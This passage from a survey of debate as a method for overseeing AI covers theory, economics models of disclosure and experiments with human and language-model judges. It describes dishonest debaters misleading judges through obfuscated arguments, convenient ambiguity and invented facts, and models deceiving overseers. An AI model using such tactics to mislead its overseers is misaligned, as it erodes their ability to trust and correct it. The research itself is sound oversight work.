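Some questions need far fewer arguments. A debater can prove a majority of five aspects by revealing three, so three arguments each are enough. Kovařík and Carey also consider questions in which each feature matters at most half as much as the one before, and each argument reveals one binary digit of a feature. If a debater reveals the most important digits first, the remaining uncertainty after 55 arguments is at most about 0.6% of the range of possible answers, even though infinitely many features remain partly or wholly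 unknown. This bound shrinks roughly as one half raised to the square root of the number of arguments.

Other questions remain hard until the end. Kovařík and Carey describe three ways in which a short debate can fail.

**One side has more to prove.** Suppose a chain is safe only if all ten links are sound, and the listener thinks each link is as likely to be broken as sound. All ten are sound, and each debater can reveal only five features. The debater who says "safe" shows five sound links, and the other talks about something irrelevant. The listener then gives the chain only a 1/32 chance (about 3%) of being safe, whatever the order of the arguments.

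A listener could settle this with one argument by announcing a rule that the debater who says "unsafe" must show a broken link or lose. Kovařík and Carey's listener can't do this, because it ignores what a debater fails to show.

**The last argument can always reverse the answer.** Suppose a lamp has many switches and is on when an odd number of them are up. If each switch is equally likely to be up or down, the listener learns nothing about whether the lamp is on until they have seen every switch. If the listener expects most switches to be down, they become confident too early, and each new switch that is up reverses their belief, as in the example with two.

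A misleading argument can take longer to answer than to make. A debater can reveal an unlikely problem that seems to defeat the rival's case, even though an equally unlikely fact resolves it. The rival must then use an argument to reveal that fact. If resolving the problem takes *k* facts, the rival needs *k* honest arguments to answer one misleading one, and the listener may run out of patience before hearing them all.

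Simultaneous debate can make this last problem worse. Suppose there are ten such problems, each with its own repair, and each debater can reveal one feature. An honest debater who speaks second can always reveal the right repair. If both speak at once, the dishonest debater can choose a problem at random, and the honest one has only a 10% chance of revealing the matching repair.

### Letting debaters make claims

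Kovařík and Carey think the most promising improvement is to let debaters make larger claims that a rival can challenge. In a debate about a picture, one debater might say that a brown patch is a dog's ear, and the other that it is the collar of a white cat. As in the debate about prime numbers, they can then narrow the disagreement to a single pixel that the listener checks. Debaters must also stand by their claims, so a false one may be hard to defend consistently.

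Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, measured how much reading such claims can save. Suppose a lamp has a million switches. In feature debate, a debater might have to reveal every one. In their format, Alice records after each switch whether the number of switches up so far is odd or even. Bob then points to a step he says is wrong. The listener reads 20 binary digits to learn which step Bob means, and three more to check it: Alice's entry before the switch, the switch itself and her entry after it.

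The total of 23 is close to the minimum. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a listener needs at least log<sub>2</sub> *n* digits when the answer depends on all *n* inputs, which is about 20 here. They also prove that some fixed multiple of log *n* digits is enough for any question that a debate of manageable length can settle. The listener saves time, but Alice still has to write a million entries.

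Bob has to read Alice's entries before he can find a mistake, so this debate can't be simultaneous. But both debaters could write out their own entries at the same time. If they disagree about the last one, the listener compares their entries for the middle switch. If those agree, the entries go from agreeing to differing somewhere in the second half, and otherwise they do so in the first half. After 20 comparisons, the listener has found a single switch before which the entries agree and after which they differ, and can look at that switch to see who is right. The listener reads 43 digits in all, about twice as many as when Bob replies to Alice, but has to check only one of the million switches.

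Both formats assume that an honest debater can work out every entry correctly. When neither debater can tell which part of an argument is false, Bob has to check parts at random, as in Li and colleagues' format. When Alice falsely claimed that two thirds of the papers supported her, each check had at least a 1/4 chance of exposing her. But if she claimed only 50 out of 99, Bob might have to check all 50.

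Each paper's reliability might depend on a similar argument, and so on through three levels. Bob would then have at least a 1 in 64 chance of following the false claims through all three. Repeating the debate a few hundred times would therefore almost certainly expose Alice, while checking every branch, with 99 parts at each level, would mean examining 970,299 claims. Li and colleagues prove that no format can do substantially better if it can use the human judge only as a source of answers to questions.

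## More than two debaters: allies, rivals and many informed parties

A debate can add more people who argue for the same side, or more people who each argue for a different answer. Allies may interfere with each other, while each new rival gives the listener another chance to pick a wrong answer. Economists have also proved results about any number of informed parties, though mostly in models that let each party reveal as much as it likes.

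### Allies on the same side

With five aspects and two arguments per debater, the partner rule removes every mistake. Now suppose each side has two allies, who show one aspect each. If the allies agree beforehand on which pair to show, they can do anything a single debater with two arguments could do, so the listener still never errs.

Allies who choose separately can lose a debate they could have won. Suppose side 1 holds only aspects 1 and 2 and shows both. Side 2 then wins if its two allies show any two different aspects of its three, except 4 and 5 together. If each ally picks one of the three at random, with equal probability, there are nine equally likely combinations. Three of them repeat an aspect and two produce 4 and 5, so side 2 wins in only four of the nine.

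Better guessing barely helps the allies. Both can see that aspect 3 is essential, but exactly one of them has to show it. If each does so with probability *p*, they succeed with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 1/2. Side 1 has an even harder task when it holds the majority, because only one pair of aspects works. If its allies pick evenly among their three aspects, they find that pair 2 times in 9.

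Both allies know the whole state, so they can solve the problem by agreeing on a convention before the debate, without talking during it. For instance, they could agree to use the first winning pair in numerical order, with the older ally showing the lower number.

The listener can also solve it by assigning topics. Suppose one ally on each side may speak only about aspects 1 to 3, and the other only about 4 and 5. The listener announces this rule:

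- If each side shows one of aspects 4 and 5, the arguments about aspects 1 to 3 decide the debate, using the circular rule for three laboratories.
- If only one side shows aspect 4 or 5, it wins if it also shows one of aspects 1 to 3, and otherwise it loses.

In the first case, aspects 4 and 5 cancel out, so the side with most of the other three should win, and the circular rule always picks that side. In the second case, one side holds both 4 and 5 and needs only one more aspect for a majority. The listener is therefore right in all 32 states. The allies can't repeat each other, and neither needs to know anything about the other's topic.

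Coordination matters more when there is more to choose from. Suppose four economists speak for each side in the minimum wage dispute, each submitting one case, and the politician ranks the resulting sets of four. If the four economists with 32 cases choose separately at random, they pick four different cases about 82% of the time, but such a set has only a 1 in 71 chance of outranking the best of the other side's 70 sets. If the other side coordinates, and a repeated case loses the debate, the politician chooses wrongly about 99% of the time. The four economists can avoid this by looking up their best set in the published ranking and taking one case each in alphabetical order.

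Glazer and Rubinstein and Heckett and Conitzer don't study teams. These figures come from applying their rules to several speakers on each side.

### Rivals with different answers

Heckett and Conitzer leave debates between three or more agents to future research, but their ranking rule extends to that case with almost no change to the proof. Suppose *N* debaters each defend a different answer, and exactly one answer is right. The listener puts every submission that any debater might make into a single random order, and the debater whose submission ranks highest wins. Each debater should still make the highest-ranked submission available to them, whatever the others do.

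Every available submission is equally likely to come top, so the error is one minus the right debater's share of them:

error = E[1 − |*C*<sub>w</sub>(*s*)| / (|*C*<sub>1</sub>(*s*)| + … + |*C*<sub>*N*</sub>(*s*)|)]

Suppose the right debater has 35,960 possible submissions, as in the minimum wage dispute, and each rival has 70.

| Debaters | Submissions available to all the rivals | Error |
|---|---|---|
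| 2 | 70 | 0.19% |
| 3 | 140 | 0.39% |
| 10 | 630 | 1.7% |
| 100 | 6,930 | 16% |
| 515 | 35,980 | 50% |

At first, each additional rival raises the error by about 0.19 percentage points. The listener can offset this by asking each debater for more cases. If the right debater has 32 cases and each of 99 rivals has eight, asking for five cases each would reduce the error from 16% to 2.7%, and asking for six would reduce it to 0.3%.

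The listener's work needn't grow with the number of debaters. The listener can check the highest-ranked submission first and move to the next only if that one contains a false case. A false submission can never win this way, although a debater with nothing to lose could still submit one and waste the listener's time.

The marking rule for debaters who know each other's evidence is harder to extend beyond two debaters because it relies on a zero-sum contest between two sides. With three debaters, the other two share whatever one loses, and a debater's best chance may depend on how those two behave towards each other. A knockout tournament avoids this by making every match a two-sided contest. With ten debaters, the right one has to win three or four matches. If each match used the marking rule, which makes about two mistakes in ten million debates, the total error would be below one in a million.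 Under the ranking rule, a knockout reduces the error from 1.7% to between 0.6% and 0.8% if the listener draws a new ranking for each match. However, the debaters have to prepare new submissions for every round.

Duplicates are a more serious weakness. Heckett and Conitzer's rule gives each debater's version of a submission its own place in the order. If 514 debaters defend the same wrong answer with the same eight cases, they have 35,980 places between them, and the wrong answer wins slightly more than half the time, although nobody has added any evidence. The listener can prevent this by ranking submissions by the answer they support, whoever makes them. The 514 copies then share 70 places, and the error returns to 0.19%. The listener must also fix the list of answers in advance, or the copies could each defend a slightly different minimum wage.

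Ranking by answer doesn't help a side whose evidence is split among allies who can't combine it. If two allies hold 16 of the 32 cases each, they can make only 3,640 submissions between them, and the error rises to 1.9%. If four allies hold eight cases each, they can make 280 submissions against the other side's 70, and the error is 20%, the same as when each economist submitted a single case.

Rivals might also pay the right debater to keep quiet. If ten debaters all value winning equally, the nine rivals together gain exactly the 98.3% chance of winning that the right debater gives up, so any payment large enough to buy silence would leave them no better off. But if a rival cares more about winning than the right debater does, for example because it is a company that could lose a fortune and its opponent is a volunteer, a payment can benefit both, and no ranking protects the listener from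 that.

### When competition brings out everything

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked whether competition brings out all the relevant facts when interested parties can offer verifiable information to a decision-maker. Economists have since adopted their definition of a verifiable message, which *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025) gives as any set of possible states that includes the true one. Under this definition, a party can be vague but can't send a message that rules out the true state.

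Milgrom and Roberts found that competition may be unnecessary if the listener is sophisticated and knows both the relevant variables and what the parties want. Suppose a seller's machine passed four of five tests. The seller can truthfully report "four" or "at least two", but not "five". A sceptical buyer knows that the seller wants to look good, so the buyer takes "at least two" to mean exactly two. The seller therefore does better by reporting four. In this *unravelling argument*, the party with the best news reveals it, then the party with the next best news has to reveal theirs to avoid looking worse than they are, and so on.

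A trusting buyer might hear "at least two" and guess three or four, so a seller with a poor machine could gain by being vague. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition isn't generally enough to protect such a listener. Ten sellers who all benefit from the same exaggeration will leave it uncorrected, just as one would. But competition can be enough if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. A rival wants to correct the buyer's opinion of the machine if it is too high, and the seller wants to correct it if it is too low. The buyer then needs less scepticism and less prior knowledge, and sometimes none. The same can happen if the listener is trying to do what is best for the parties. In other settings, the listener needs both competition and scepticism.

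This conclusion doesn't carry over to the debate with five aspects, even though the two sides are completely opposed. A debater may know which facts would correct the listener's mistake but can make only one argument, and correcting the mistake may take three.

### Correcting a claim with very little proof

Lipman and Seppi (1995), in *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, studied parties who speak in turn and can prove only part of what they know. The decision-maker may know almost nothing about the parties' preferences or strategies. Lipman and Seppi worked out exactly when some way of interpreting the messages still leads the decision-maker to the whole truth. Very little proof is enough if the decision-maker knows that the parties' preferences conflict, since someone will then want to correct any false conclusion. *Partial Provability in Communication Games*,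 the earlier 1992 version, gives trials, lobbying and contests for control of companies as examples.

A party can make a detailed claim, and the listener believes it unless somebody disproves it. A truthful party doesn't have to prove the whole claim, and an opponent can defeat a false claim by disproving one part of it. Glazer and Rubinstein's error-free debate, in which side 1 names three aspects and side 2 has to disprove one, works the same way.

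It depends on the opponent hearing the claim first. Suppose side 1 holds two aspects and claims those two plus one it doesn't hold. If side 2 speaks at the same time, it has to guess which of its own three aspects side 1 has falsely claimed, so it exposes the lie only a third of the time. Averaged over all 32 states, the error rises from zero to about 30%.

Allies can partly make up for not hearing the opponent's claim. If two allies speak against side 1 and coordinate their random choices so that they never show the same aspect, the error falls to about 13%. With three allies it falls to zero, but side 2 has then shown a majority of aspects in its favor. A format that relies on refutation therefore loses much of its advantage when everyone speaks at once, and adding enough speakers to restore it takes as many arguments as proving the case directly.

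### Parties who may not know the facts

The unravelling argument fails if silence could mean ignorance. In Shin (1994), *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion*, an arbitrator has to decide how much a defendant should pay a plaintiff. Each party may have learned whether the right amount is above or below certain figures. The parties submit their evidence simultaneously, and can withhold findings but can't falsify them. The arbitrator can verify what they submit, but not how much else they know.

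Glazer and Rubinstein describe an equilibrium of this model in which each party reports only findings that favor its side. The plaintiff discloses findings that the amount is above some figure, and the defendant discloses findings that it is below some figure. The arbitrator can't treat silence as proof that a party is hiding an unfavorable finding, because the party may have no finding at all. Even so, Shin showed that in some equilibria the arbitrator can decide by a simple rule that uses only the probabilities of the possible amounts.

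A smaller example shows how the listener might interpret silence. Suppose a dispute depends on one document, which is equally likely to favour either side. The plaintiff has found it with probability 90% and the defendant with probability 50%, independently of each other, and each shows it only if it helps their own case. If neither shows it, the listener should count the silence more heavily against the plaintiff, who was more likely to have found it. The probability that the document favours the plaintiff and the plaintiff missed it is 5%, while the probability that it favours the defendant and the defendant missed it is 25%. The listener should therefore decide for the defendant, whom the document favours in five out of six such cases.

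More allies help here, provided they find things out independently. Suppose each person on the plaintiff's side has a 50% chance of having found the document, and the listener decides for the defendant if none of them shows it.

| People on the plaintiff's side | Error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 25% |
| 2 | 12.5% |
| 4 | 3.1% |
| 10 | 0.05% |

The listener errs only if the document favours the plaintiff and everyone on that side has missed it. If all ten people searched the same filing cabinet, the error would stay at 25%. Adding a defendant who has an even chance of finding the document doesn't reduce these errors either, because the defendant has a reason to produce it only when it supports the decision the listener would have made anyway.

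*Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026) studies parties who may be uninformed and may have to pay to disclose what they know. Suppose two allies both want the listener's opinion to be high. If they report in turn, a second ally who is more likely to be informed is willing to disclose less favourable evidence, because silence would look worse to the listener. The listener always does better with both allies than with the first alone. Whether the allies should report in turn or at the same time depends on the case.

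When disclosure is free, the first ally reports exactly as they would alone. The second adjusts to what the listener already believes, and can disclose more or less on average as a result. For instance, if the first report is very favourable, the second ally may withhold good evidence because it would still lower the listener's opinion.

### Parties who choose what to investigate

Another branch of economics, called *Bayesian persuasion*, studies parties who don't know the truth at the start but can choose how to investigate it. *Sequential persuasion* (Li and Norman, 2021) gives the example of the lawsuit over Harvard's admissions, in which economists for the two sides analysed the same data using different statistical models and reached very different conclusions.

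Suppose a product is good with probability 30%, and a buyer will buy it if the chance that it is good is at least 50%. The seller can design any test, but has to accept the result. The best test for the seller passes every good product and three in seven of the bad ones. The product passes 60% of the time, and half the products that pass are good. The buyer buys everything that passes and is wrong 30% of the time, as often as if they had bought nothing.

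If a competitor who wants to prevent the sale can also run tests, it gains by adding a perfect one after a pass, because half of those sales would then fall through. If the buyer is uncertain but not ready to buy, the seller gains by testing further. Whenever the buyer is uncertain, one party wants to reveal more, so between them they reveal everything and the error falls to zero.

Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*, extended this kind of reasoning to any number of parties. The parties choose their tests publicly, see the results privately and then send verifiable messages about them. Any party can add information but none can remove what another has revealed, so the listener can remain uncertain only if every party is content with that. More competition therefore tends to increase what the listener learns, because each additional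 party must also be content.

Norman's *On Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders* describes three assumptions behind the claim that adding parties can't reduce the information revealed: the parties move simultaneously, they don't choose at random, and their tests can depend on each other in any way. The claim can fail if any one of these doesn't hold. The third matters because a party may want to look further only when a rival's test gives a particular result, which it can't do if its test has to be separate from the rival's.

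Competition can also encourage sellers to be open when each reveals information only about its own product. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) analyses identical sellers trying to win one buyer. Each seller reveals more as the number of sellers grows, and with infinitely many sellers, each reveals everything.

Suppose each product has an even chance of being good, and all the other sellers reveal theirs fully. A seller who reveals nothing leaves the buyer with an even chance that its product is good, so it wins only if every rival's product is bad. With three sellers, it wins 25% of the time, while a seller who reveals everything wins 33% of the time. With ten, the figures are 0.2% and 10%. A seller with a bad product still gains slightly by leaving some doubt, but only when all the other products are bad too, so this advantage disappears as the number of sellers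 grows. Under the ranking rule, by contrast, more rivals raise the error, because the rule depends on how much each one could have submitted, and every rival has some chance of coming top.

### Why taking turns can reveal less

Li and Norman compared parties who choose their tests simultaneously with parties who take turns and see the earlier choices. They found that taking turns can never produce a more informative outcome if the simultaneous game meets Norman's other two assumptions. When there are only two possible states of the world, simultaneous persuasion is always at least as informative as taking turns. With more states, each outcome may contain information that the other lacks.

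This seems to contradict Glazer and Rubinstein, who calculated a minimum of three mistakes for a sequential debate and five for a simultaneous one. Correcting their sum lowers the five to four and a half, but sequential debate still has the lower minimum. A small example shows how taking turns can discourage disclosure. Suppose two advisers can each order either of two tests. The first adviser prefers one test to none, and none to both. The second prefers none to both, and both to one.

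If the two advisers decide at the same time and neither chooses at random, both tests take place. If no test were ordered, the first adviser would want to order one, and if only one were ordered, the second adviser would want to order the other. If the first adviser decides before the second, ordering one test would provoke the second into ordering the other, so the first orders none. The second then orders none either, and the listener learns nothing.

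That threat doesn't arise in Glazer and Rubinstein's debate, because the two sides want opposite outcomes and each has to show something if it can. The second debater there learns how best to use a single argument, and the listener can design a rule that makes this help the right side. Li and Norman point out that their own model doesn't limit how much information one argument can carry. If two completely opposed parties could reveal everything, the order wouldn't need to matter. Wu (2018) proved in *Sequential Bayesian Persuasion* that full revelation is always possible in equilibrium when the parties' interests are completely opposed, even if they move in turn.

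The advice to let debaters take turns applies when arguments are scarce, the sides are opposed and the listener can choose the rule. Advisers with partly shared interests and plenty of time may reveal more if they report simultaneously.

The missing limit also explains Li and Norman's surprising conclusion about rebuttals. If party 1 speaks, then party 2, then party 3 twice, then party 2 again, the beliefs that could survive to the end are the same as if each had spoken once, in the order 1, 3, 2. This is because a party can reveal in its last turn anything it could have revealed earlier. An extra turn at the very start can still be valuable, because it lets a party choose among the outcomes that the others would not change. Li and Norman think that real debates have many rounds because parties know different things, or because one argument can contain only so much.

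Adding a party who speaks first can't make the outcome less informative, but adding one who speaks later can, because earlier parties may reveal less for fear of the new party's reply.

### When everyone would rather keep quiet

Simultaneous disclosure has its own weakness when both parties want to hide the same fact. Suppose two managers both know about a defect that would embarrass them. If each expects the other to report it, neither gains by hiding it, so full disclosure is an equilibrium. But each manager does just as well by staying silent in that case, and does better by staying silent if the other does too.

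Hu and Sobel (2018), in *Sequential Versus Simultaneous Disclosure*, found that simultaneous disclosure permits full revelation where sequential disclosure generally doesn't, because knowing what others have reported weakens a party's incentive to be open. But they doubted that full revelation is a convincing equilibrium when it goes against the parties' interests. In one of their results, repeatedly removing strategies that are never better and sometimes worse than an alternative leaves only the outcome the parties like best. The managers can therefore hide the defect without ever discussing it.

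A listener who wants to avoid this should include someone who gains from disclosure. Li and Norman's test for choosing the parties is that, for each belief at which the listener might remain uncertain, at least one party should prefer the whole truth to come out. The listener needs to check only a limited number of beliefs, those at the corners of the regions where the best decision stays the same. If the test succeeds at each of them, full revelation is the only possible outcome, whether the parties speak simultaneously, in turn or in some mixture of the two. In the sale of the product, the seller and the competitor together pass the test. Sellers who all wanted the sale would fail it, however many there were.

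### Committees that speak at once and then vote

The speakers may also be the people who decide. In *Deliberation and Voting Rules*, Austen-Smith and Feddersen (2002) studied a three-person committee choosing between the status quo and an alternative. Each member privately leans towards one of them and may also have some unreliable evidence about which is better for everyone. They all speak simultaneously and then vote. Nobody can prove what they say, so the others have to judge whether a speaker has a reason to be honest. Economists call such statements *cheap talk*.

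How much the members can persuade each other depends on how much weight they give their private interests. If each piece of evidence is right with probability *p*, a lead of one piece for either option persuades everyone when that weight is below (2*p* − 1)/(2*p*). For evidence that is right 80% of the time, the limit is 37.5%.

Austen-Smith and Feddersen looked for equilibria in which no member chooses at random and the committee decides as well as it could if all its evidence were public. Without discussion, no such equilibrium exists under majority or unanimous voting. Discussion makes one possible under majority voting, but not under unanimity. Under unanimity, discussion can also lead the committee to reject an option that every member would have supported after seeing all the evidence, when a vote without discussion would have avoided the mistake. Discussion never adds such mistakes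 under majority voting. The rules probably differ because a single member can block a change under unanimity, so anyone who wants the change has more reason to exaggerate the evidence for it.

Gerardi and Yariv had argued that the voting rule hardly matters once people can talk. A committee could settle on an answer during the discussion and then vote for it unanimously. Under any rule short of unanimity, no single member could change the result, so nobody would have a reason to vote differently. Austen-Smith and Feddersen exclude this by assuming that members vote as if their own vote might decide the result. Under that assumption, if four of seven members prefer one option whatever they hear, it wins under majority voting but loses when five votes are required.

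In cheap-talk models, too, neither simultaneous nor sequential reporting is always better for the listener. Blanchenay describes a 1993 model by Austen-Smith in which a legislature consults two committees and learns more when they report in turn. Li and Norman cite other cheap-talk models in which full revelation is easier when the experts speak simultaneously.

A 2009 model by Gershkov and Szentes, which Blanchenay also describes, combines features of both formats. Its committee members need an incentive to gather information. The best procedure is to ask them one at a time, without telling them their place in the queue or what anyone else has reported, and to stop once the answer is certain enough. Each member knows that the questions would probably have stopped earlier if the answer had been clear, so being asked suggests that their report may decide the matter. That gives them a reason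 to gather information and report it honestly.

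## Experiments with two debaters and a judge

Researchers who test debates in ordinary language usually drop both the ban on false evidence and the announced rule. Their debaters can mislead, and their judges pick whichever answer they find more convincing.

### Why OpenAI's debaters moved at once

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debates they ran at OpenAI in 2019, with people standing in for AI systems. Two people who understood a physics problem argued for different answers. One was honest, and the other defended an answer that was clearly worse. A judge who didn't understand the problem then chose between them. One problem asked what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts (it stays the same). The researchers wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

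At first the debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text. This didn't work reliably, even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate. The dishonest debater ignored questions, pretended not to understand them or asked new ones to gain time. A dishonest debater who got to set the terms could also break the problem down in a misleading way and then say only true things, which left the honest one attacking that framework instead of building a case.

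Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, worried that attacking and defending might not be equally easy, a known problem in competitive debating. Barnes and colleagues also suspected that going first or last might be an advantage. They therefore made the two sides' tasks identical and had both sides move at once:

1. Each debater writes an argument of two to four claims, in at most 250 characters.
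2. Each writes objections to the other's argument, again in at most 250 characters.
3. Each decides which of the other's objections to accept and which to contest.
4. One contested objection becomes the subject of the next round. To make the test hard, the dishonest debater chooses which.
5. When the debaters reach a fixed number of rounds, or have nothing left to contest, the judge decides the last round. Whoever wins it wins the debate.

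The debate is simultaneous only within each step, because the debaters have read each other's arguments by the time they object. Most later experiments with language models work the same way, so they fall between Glazer and Rubinstein's two formats.

The debaters in this procedure can defend any two answers, not just yes and no, so a judge could compare "the water rises" with "the water stays level" directly. A yes-or-no debate can also cover an open question by asking whether to do whatever the debater thinks best, but it is then harder to say exactly what the question means.

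The short arguments created a new problem, ambiguity. In a debate about an iceberg containing air, the dishonest debater said that when the air escaped, the iceberg's displacement would increase and the water would spill over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but the water needn't spill over. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase in displacement would make the water spill over, but the displacement doesn't change. The dishonest debater could wait for the objection and then choose the more convenient meaning.

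Barnes and colleagues responded by letting each debater question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate. The copy has to say what "the iceberg" means without knowing which objection is coming. This protects the honest debater much as simultaneous turns do, because the opponent can't fit the answer to the objection. Human debaters can't be copied, so one version of the rules lets a debater who gets an unexpected answer rewind the debate and hold the opponent to that answer.

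These questions helped in several examples, but not with obfuscated arguments, which the rules treated as correct if the honest debater couldn't find the flaw.

Barnes and colleagues kept the theory's assumption that both debaters know the facts. They also told judges to assume that one debater never lied or misled, which came close to announcing a rule. A judge could then decide the debate on a single exposed lie, without weighing everything each side had said.

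### Language models as debaters and judges

By 2024, researchers were using language models as both the debaters and the judge. Akbir Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about a text that the judge couldn't read, with both debaters writing at the same time in each round. The judge saw short quotations that a tool had checked against the text. This enforced part of the theory's ban on false evidence, since debaters couldn't pass off an invented quotation as genuine, though they could still misinterpret a real one. Judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, but being able to ask questions didn't improve their accuracy.

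In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues extended this work to nine sets of questions, including some on mathematics, science and logic. Gemini 1.5 Pro played both debaters, who wrote simultaneously for three rounds. The judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro and three weaker models.

Kenton and colleagues compared debate with two alternatives. In the first, the judge answered the question without help. In the second, called *consultancy*, the judge questioned a single model that argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time.

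Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task, but this is a weak comparison, because in half of consultancies the judge hears only an argument for the wrong answer. When the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, all but the weakest judge also did better with debate than when answering without help. Debate didn't beat giving the judge the text. When the debaters had no extra information, debate helped the two mid-strength judges slightly or not at all. Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse on the text-only questions of this kind after hearing copies of itself debate than when it answered directly.

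Kenton and colleagues also looked separately at cases where a model argued for the answer it would have chosen. A consultant that had chosen the wrong answer was about as convincing as one that had chosen the right answer. The judge was much better at noticing a wrong choice in a debate than with a consultant, but a little more likely to reject a right one.

Cutting the debate from three rounds to one made no significant difference. A one-round debate is fully simultaneous, so any benefit these judges got from debate seems to have come from hearing both sides rather than from hearing them answer each other.

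The theory also assumes that debaters argue as well as they can, but these models had no training in debate. Their developers had trained them to be honest, which may have handicapped the one defending the wrong answer.

### People and models who start out wrong

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues reported a test of whether debate could correct judges who already held a false belief. They wrote ten pairs of statements on each of ten scientific and technical topics that most people know little about, with one true and one false statement in each pair. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters. In each of three rounds, each debater wrote up to 100 words after seeing only the previous rounds. The researchers then presented each pair's arguments in both orders, which made 200 debates.

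One debate concerned American policy on supersonic flight in the 1970s. The debater with the true statement argued that the government had restricted an existing market, and pointed to Concorde. The other replied that research had shown supersonic travel to be unworkable, and that nobody can ban something that doesn't exist. The judges were told not to look anything up, so they could not check directly which debater was inventing facts. This experiment therefore drops the theory's ban on false arguments completely.

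Each of the 92 judges read one of these debates. Before reading it, 41.3% of them chose the true statement, and afterwards 57.6% did. The first figure is below 50% partly because about half of the judges held a false belief about the general topic. Another 80 people questioned a single consultant, and their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The rise after debate could in principle mean very little, since anyone who dropped their first answer and guessed would also move towards 50%. The changes of mind are better evidence:

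| | Started wrong and switched | Started right and switched |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| Consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

Debate mostly changed the minds of people who were initially wrong, while consultancy changed the minds of those who were initially right about as often as those who were wrong. Yet people were more confident after consultancy. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 58 to 68 after debate.

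Even so, 57.6% is far below the 90% that Barnes and colleagues wanted, and with 92 judges it isn't clearly better than a coin toss. Judges who were more confident after the debate were right more often. In a larger pool that included people who went on to discuss the debate with others, 61% were right overall, compared with 74% of those whose confidence was at least 75. When Carro and colleagues grouped judges of the same debate into threes, the majority was right 62.5% of the time, or 65.3% when the votes of more confident judges had more weight. Discussing the debate before answering again didn't improve people's accuracy.

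Eight language models judged the same debates. The table shows how often each judge chose the true statement. Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma are statistically significant.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
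| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |

Carro and colleagues think that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack. Their model judges had probably been trained on the relevant facts already, so they had little to gain from the debate and could easily be misled by it. This would also explain why debate did help Khan and colleagues' model judges, which couldn't see the text under discussion.

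Carro and colleagues instructed model judges to hold a true or a false belief about each topic, so that they sometimes started out wrong. Debate raised the average accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50% to 60%, and that of GPT-4o from 54% to 61%. GPT-5.2 hardly changed on average, because debate pushed it further towards whichever belief it had. Its accuracy rose from 86% to 99% with a true belief and fell from 17% to 6% with a false one. These results are hard to interpret, since a model may stick to a belief only because it was instructed to hold it.

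Some models did improve, so the study's title slightly overstates the contrast between humans who correct themselves and weaker models that don't. People may have improved more because they knew less than the debaters, but they also differ from language models in many other ways, and the experiment didn't vary the knowledge gap separately.

### How much honesty pays

All these experiments measure how often the judge is right. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) argues that this is the wrong measure if the aim is to reward AI systems for honesty. A judge who believes whatever a model says will usually be right, because language models usually choose the right answer on questions they can handle. But a model that decided to lie would convince this judge just as easily.

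They propose measuring how much better a model does by telling the truth. The same model goes through the procedure twice with the same question. The first time it argues for the true answer, and the judge ends up giving that answer a probability of *p*<sub>true</sub>. The second time it argues for the false answer, and the judge gives that answer a probability of *p*<sub>false</sub>. The *agent score difference* is:

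agent score difference = log *p*<sub>true</sub> − log *p*<sub>false</sub>

If the judge believes an honest model with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. The judge who believes everything has a probability of 1 in both cases, so the difference is zero.

The 0.8 and 0.6 add up to more than 1 because they come from two different conversations. This can't happen in a simultaneous debate between identical debaters, because one copy of the model argues for the true answer and the other for the false one, and the judge reads the same transcript whichever copy we score. If the true answer gets 0.8, the false one gets 0.2, and the difference is log 0.8 − log 0.2, or about 1.39. This difference depends only on the probability the judge gives the true answer, so the new measure and the judge's own score are equivalent here.

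In a sequential debate, the average probability the judge gives the true answer does not determine the agent score difference, because the debaters have different roles. Suppose the judge believes the second speaker with probability 0.8 if that speaker is honest and 0.6 if not. The true answer then gets 0.8 when the second speaker is honest and 0.4 when they lie, an average of 0.6. The agent score difference for the second speaker is 0.29. The judge believes the first speaker with probability 0.4 when they are honest and 0.2 when they lie, so their difference is 0.69. If the judge in a simultaneous debate always gave the true answer 0.6, the average would be the same, but the difference would be 0.41 for both debaters.

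Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 school mathematics questions. GPT-4o mini was the judge, and some of the debaters had a calculator. Debaters could again argue falsely, and the judge had no announced rule. The scores below use a variant of the formula with a maximum of 2.

| Method | Two turns | Four turns |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous debate | 1.38 | 1.42 |
| Sequential debate | 1.39 | 1.37 |
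| Consultancy, consultant starts | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Consultancy, judge starts | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Judge answers alone | 1.24 | – |

Neither the order nor the number of turns had a significant effect. These scores mean that in simultaneous debate the judge gave the right answer a probability of about 85% on average. Debate did only a little better than letting the judge decide alone, while questioning a single advocate did much worse.

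### Whether it helps to speak last

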